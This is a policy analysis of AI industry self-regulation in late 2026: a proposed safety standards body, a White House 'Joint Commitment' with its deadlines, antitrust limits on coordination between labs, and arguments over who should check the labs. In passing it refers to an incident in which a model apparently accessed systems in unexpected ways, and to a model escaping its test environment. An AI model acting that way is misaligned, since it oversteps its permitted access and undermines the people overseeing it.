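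The working group has discussed several people for the top posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. According to 金融界, the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. Candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Some of the people discussed had not heard from the group when the report came out.

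These names would give SAFA credibility, but both possible advisers have ties it would need to manage. METR reviews frontier developers' safety work, so Barnes would help set qualifications for her own field. Christiano would have a role at one of the companies whose models SAFA assesses. A person who had worked with the FMF was sceptical of the plan and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another organisation.

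### The White House Joint Commitment

On 29 September, five days after the report on SAFA, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. Two weeks earlier, Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". He called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

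Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* summarises the document's four points as technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The original contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

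| Point | First steps | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment | Announce a roadmap | 31 December 2026 |
| | Put minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Staff with the power to oversee models | Form an internal safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent assessment | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Review by an independent committee of the board | Aim to hold a meeting on compliance | 31 January 2027 |

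The controls partly respond to the Hugging Face incident, since the companies promised to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, and each company writes its own minimum standards. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. SAFA is supposed to set qualifications for auditors, and the companies have to hire theirs before it exists.

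The Joint Commitment has an official body to follow it up, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced it on 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), and it had adopted a charter by 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. The task force can put some pressure on the companies by calling them to meetings and publicising their deadlines, but it has no announced power to punish a company that is late. *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the commitment as leaving the policing to the companies.

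The accord may give the FMF a new role. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, says that the task force and the companies will now communicate through the FMF. This would be evidence that the government relies on the FMF, but it comes from a small website, and The Jerusalem Post's account of the meeting doesn't mention it. The arrangement would also be awkward, because Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but don't belong to the FMF, while Amazon and Microsoft belong to the FMF but didn't sign.

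The other international texts of that autumn place fewer demands on individual companies. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles are also declarations, and neither creates a standing body to enforce it. The Joint Commitment has no enforcer either, but it has six named signatories, dated tasks and officials who meet the companies to discuss them. By February, outsiders should be able to ask each company who its auditor is and whether its board committee has met. The White House commitments of 2023 had no such timetable.

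### Where competition law draws the line

Competition law limits what the labs can agree on, especially if no government body supervises them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on the subject, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic does not break this law if it decides on its own to delay a model, even if OpenAI notices and does the same, but the two companies risk breaking it if they promise each other to wait.

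Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. For most others, including agreements on technical standards, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. The table roughly shows how this might apply to AI developers, although a real case would depend on its details.

| What the rivals do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about a jailbreak | Low | The information concerns safety and has little to do with price or strategy |
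| Adopt the same safety test, but choose their own release dates | Usually low | Customers still benefit from competition, provided that the test is fair to other developers |
| Refuse to work with any company that SAFA hasn't approved | Higher | The refusal could shut out a competitor |
| Tell one another their release plans | High | Each could delay its own model, knowing that it would lose no customers |
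| Agree that nobody will release a stronger model for six months | Highest | The agreement directly limits what customers can buy |

The FMF's information-sharing agreement stays near the top of the table because members may use the shared information only for safety and security. SAFA's standards could fall in the second or third row, depending on who writes them and what happens to companies outside the group.

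Older cases show that companies can use a safety standard to shut out a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had packed a standards association's annual meeting with supporters, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. The Supreme Court held that this was not lobbying protected from antitrust liability. SAFA's founders would risk a similar claim if they wrote a test that open-weight models could not pass for reasons unrelated to safety.

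An agreed slowdown is harder to defend. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. An AI company that justified a joint pause by citing the dangers of a race would be making a similar argument. A narrower agreement that let each company release its model once it passed a published test might be easier to defend.

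Four consumers filed a suit in San Francisco on 18 September, alleging that the push to slow AI development is a horizontal agreement, meaning one between direct competitors, to restrain the improvement of products. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the defendants as four of Meta's rivals. Microsoft is not among them and, like Meta, had not publicly accepted the proposal to coordinate. In the week before the suit, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. The consumers will need to show that the companies agreed on something, and public statements of support are fairly weak evidence of that. It isn't clear how far the case has progressed since September.

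Thomas wants Congress to protect the labs from suits like this by including an exception for safety coordination in the law that creates his SRO. In the meantime, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and shield it from antitrust liability. The developers would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy from companies that didn't follow the approved standards, which would give developers a reason to join before Congress acted.

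People who distrust the largest labs have good reason to worry about an exemption from competition law. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these labs and came last in the 2025 comparison of safety frameworks, so Gomez also has commercial reasons to object. But competition law is one of the few protections that smaller companies and customers have against a group like SAFA, and an exemption would weaken it. Thomas's supervisor would partly replace that protection by reviewing every rule, but SAFA would have no such supervisor.

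The Super Intelligence Force does not solve the labs' legal problem. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, helps lead it, so the companies might take the force's encouragement as a sign that the agency won't sue them. But private plaintiffs such as the four consumers can bring their own cases even if the agency doesn't.

### The arguments over who should check the labs

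Supporters of SAFA can argue that the labs understand their models best and can act faster than Congress. If someone discovers a new way for a model to escape its test environment, engineers from three companies could agree on a better test within weeks. Altman told a conference in September that the industry wanted to "coordinate and make sure we have enough time to do this safely", according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). He also called for a culture of transparent accident reporting, which fits SAFA's planned work on incidents.

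However, expertise doesn't give a company a reason to act on what it knows. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI already had people with the relevant knowledge, so a standards body it helped to run would have been useful in that case only if the body could have overruled OpenAI's executives. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

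Thomas and others who favour supervised self-regulation want to combine the industry's knowledge with a government body's power to intervene. Congress has used this model for brokers, futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Thomas thinks companies would support enforcement more than one might expect, because each wants its rivals examined. An SRO could also pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress does not allow government agencies to do.

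The model still depends on a supervisor that is competent and willing to act, and FINRA's history shows that both the private body and its supervisor can miss a serious fraud. In AI, the supervisor would have to understand the technology well enough to recognise a weak rule, so it would need some of the same expensive experts. A president who opposed regulation could also appoint a supervisor who never used its powers. Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give a public agency every advantage of an SRO. He prefers an SRO because Congress has repeatedly given SROs these features but has never given them all to a direct regulator.

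Supporters of public regulation think that people whom AI could harm should not have to rely on its makers' promises. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants robust legal liability and regulation, and changes to the competitive race that encourages developers to make unsafe decisions. He points out that the American public bears the consequences of those decisions. A public regulator would also cover companies such as Meta that might never join SAFA.

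The main difficulty in the United States is getting a law through Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson has called consensus on AI legislation "elusive" and said that technological progress has made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. Thomas's SRO would also need an act of Congress, so it has little advantage over a regulator in this respect. The European Commission already has powers to enforce the AI Act, which shows that a government can regulate these companies directly, though American legislators may not.

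Analysts who prefer market solutions have been kinder to the Joint Commitment. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but says it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered. One advantage of a voluntary accord is that it doesn't require a start-up to obtain a licence or pay for audits designed for companies as large as Google. The companies can also revise it easily if a control turns out to be useless. But a company can abandon a voluntary control just as easily when it becomes expensive, and four of the FMF's six members had already weakened their promises to pause. Customers might punish a company for this, but they often can't see it happen, and many of the people a dangerous model could harm are not its customers.

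Zuckerberg refused to join the push for a coordinated slowdown, citing liability and competition. The case for letting each company manage its own risks is that companies already have reasons to be careful, since victims can sue them and customers can choose a safer rival. Separate approaches also prevent one mistaken standard from spreading to the whole industry. There is some evidence that liability is becoming a serious concern. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

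Zuckerberg signed the Joint Commitment and told reporters, "this is a start". This is compatible with his earlier refusal, because the accord calls for each company to control its own models and doesn't set a common pace. However, a lawsuit can compensate victims only after the harm, and no AI company could pay for the worst outcomes its critics fear. Competition also rewards developers for releasing models before their rivals do. Meta's own poor grade for current harm weakens the case for leaving companies to themselves.
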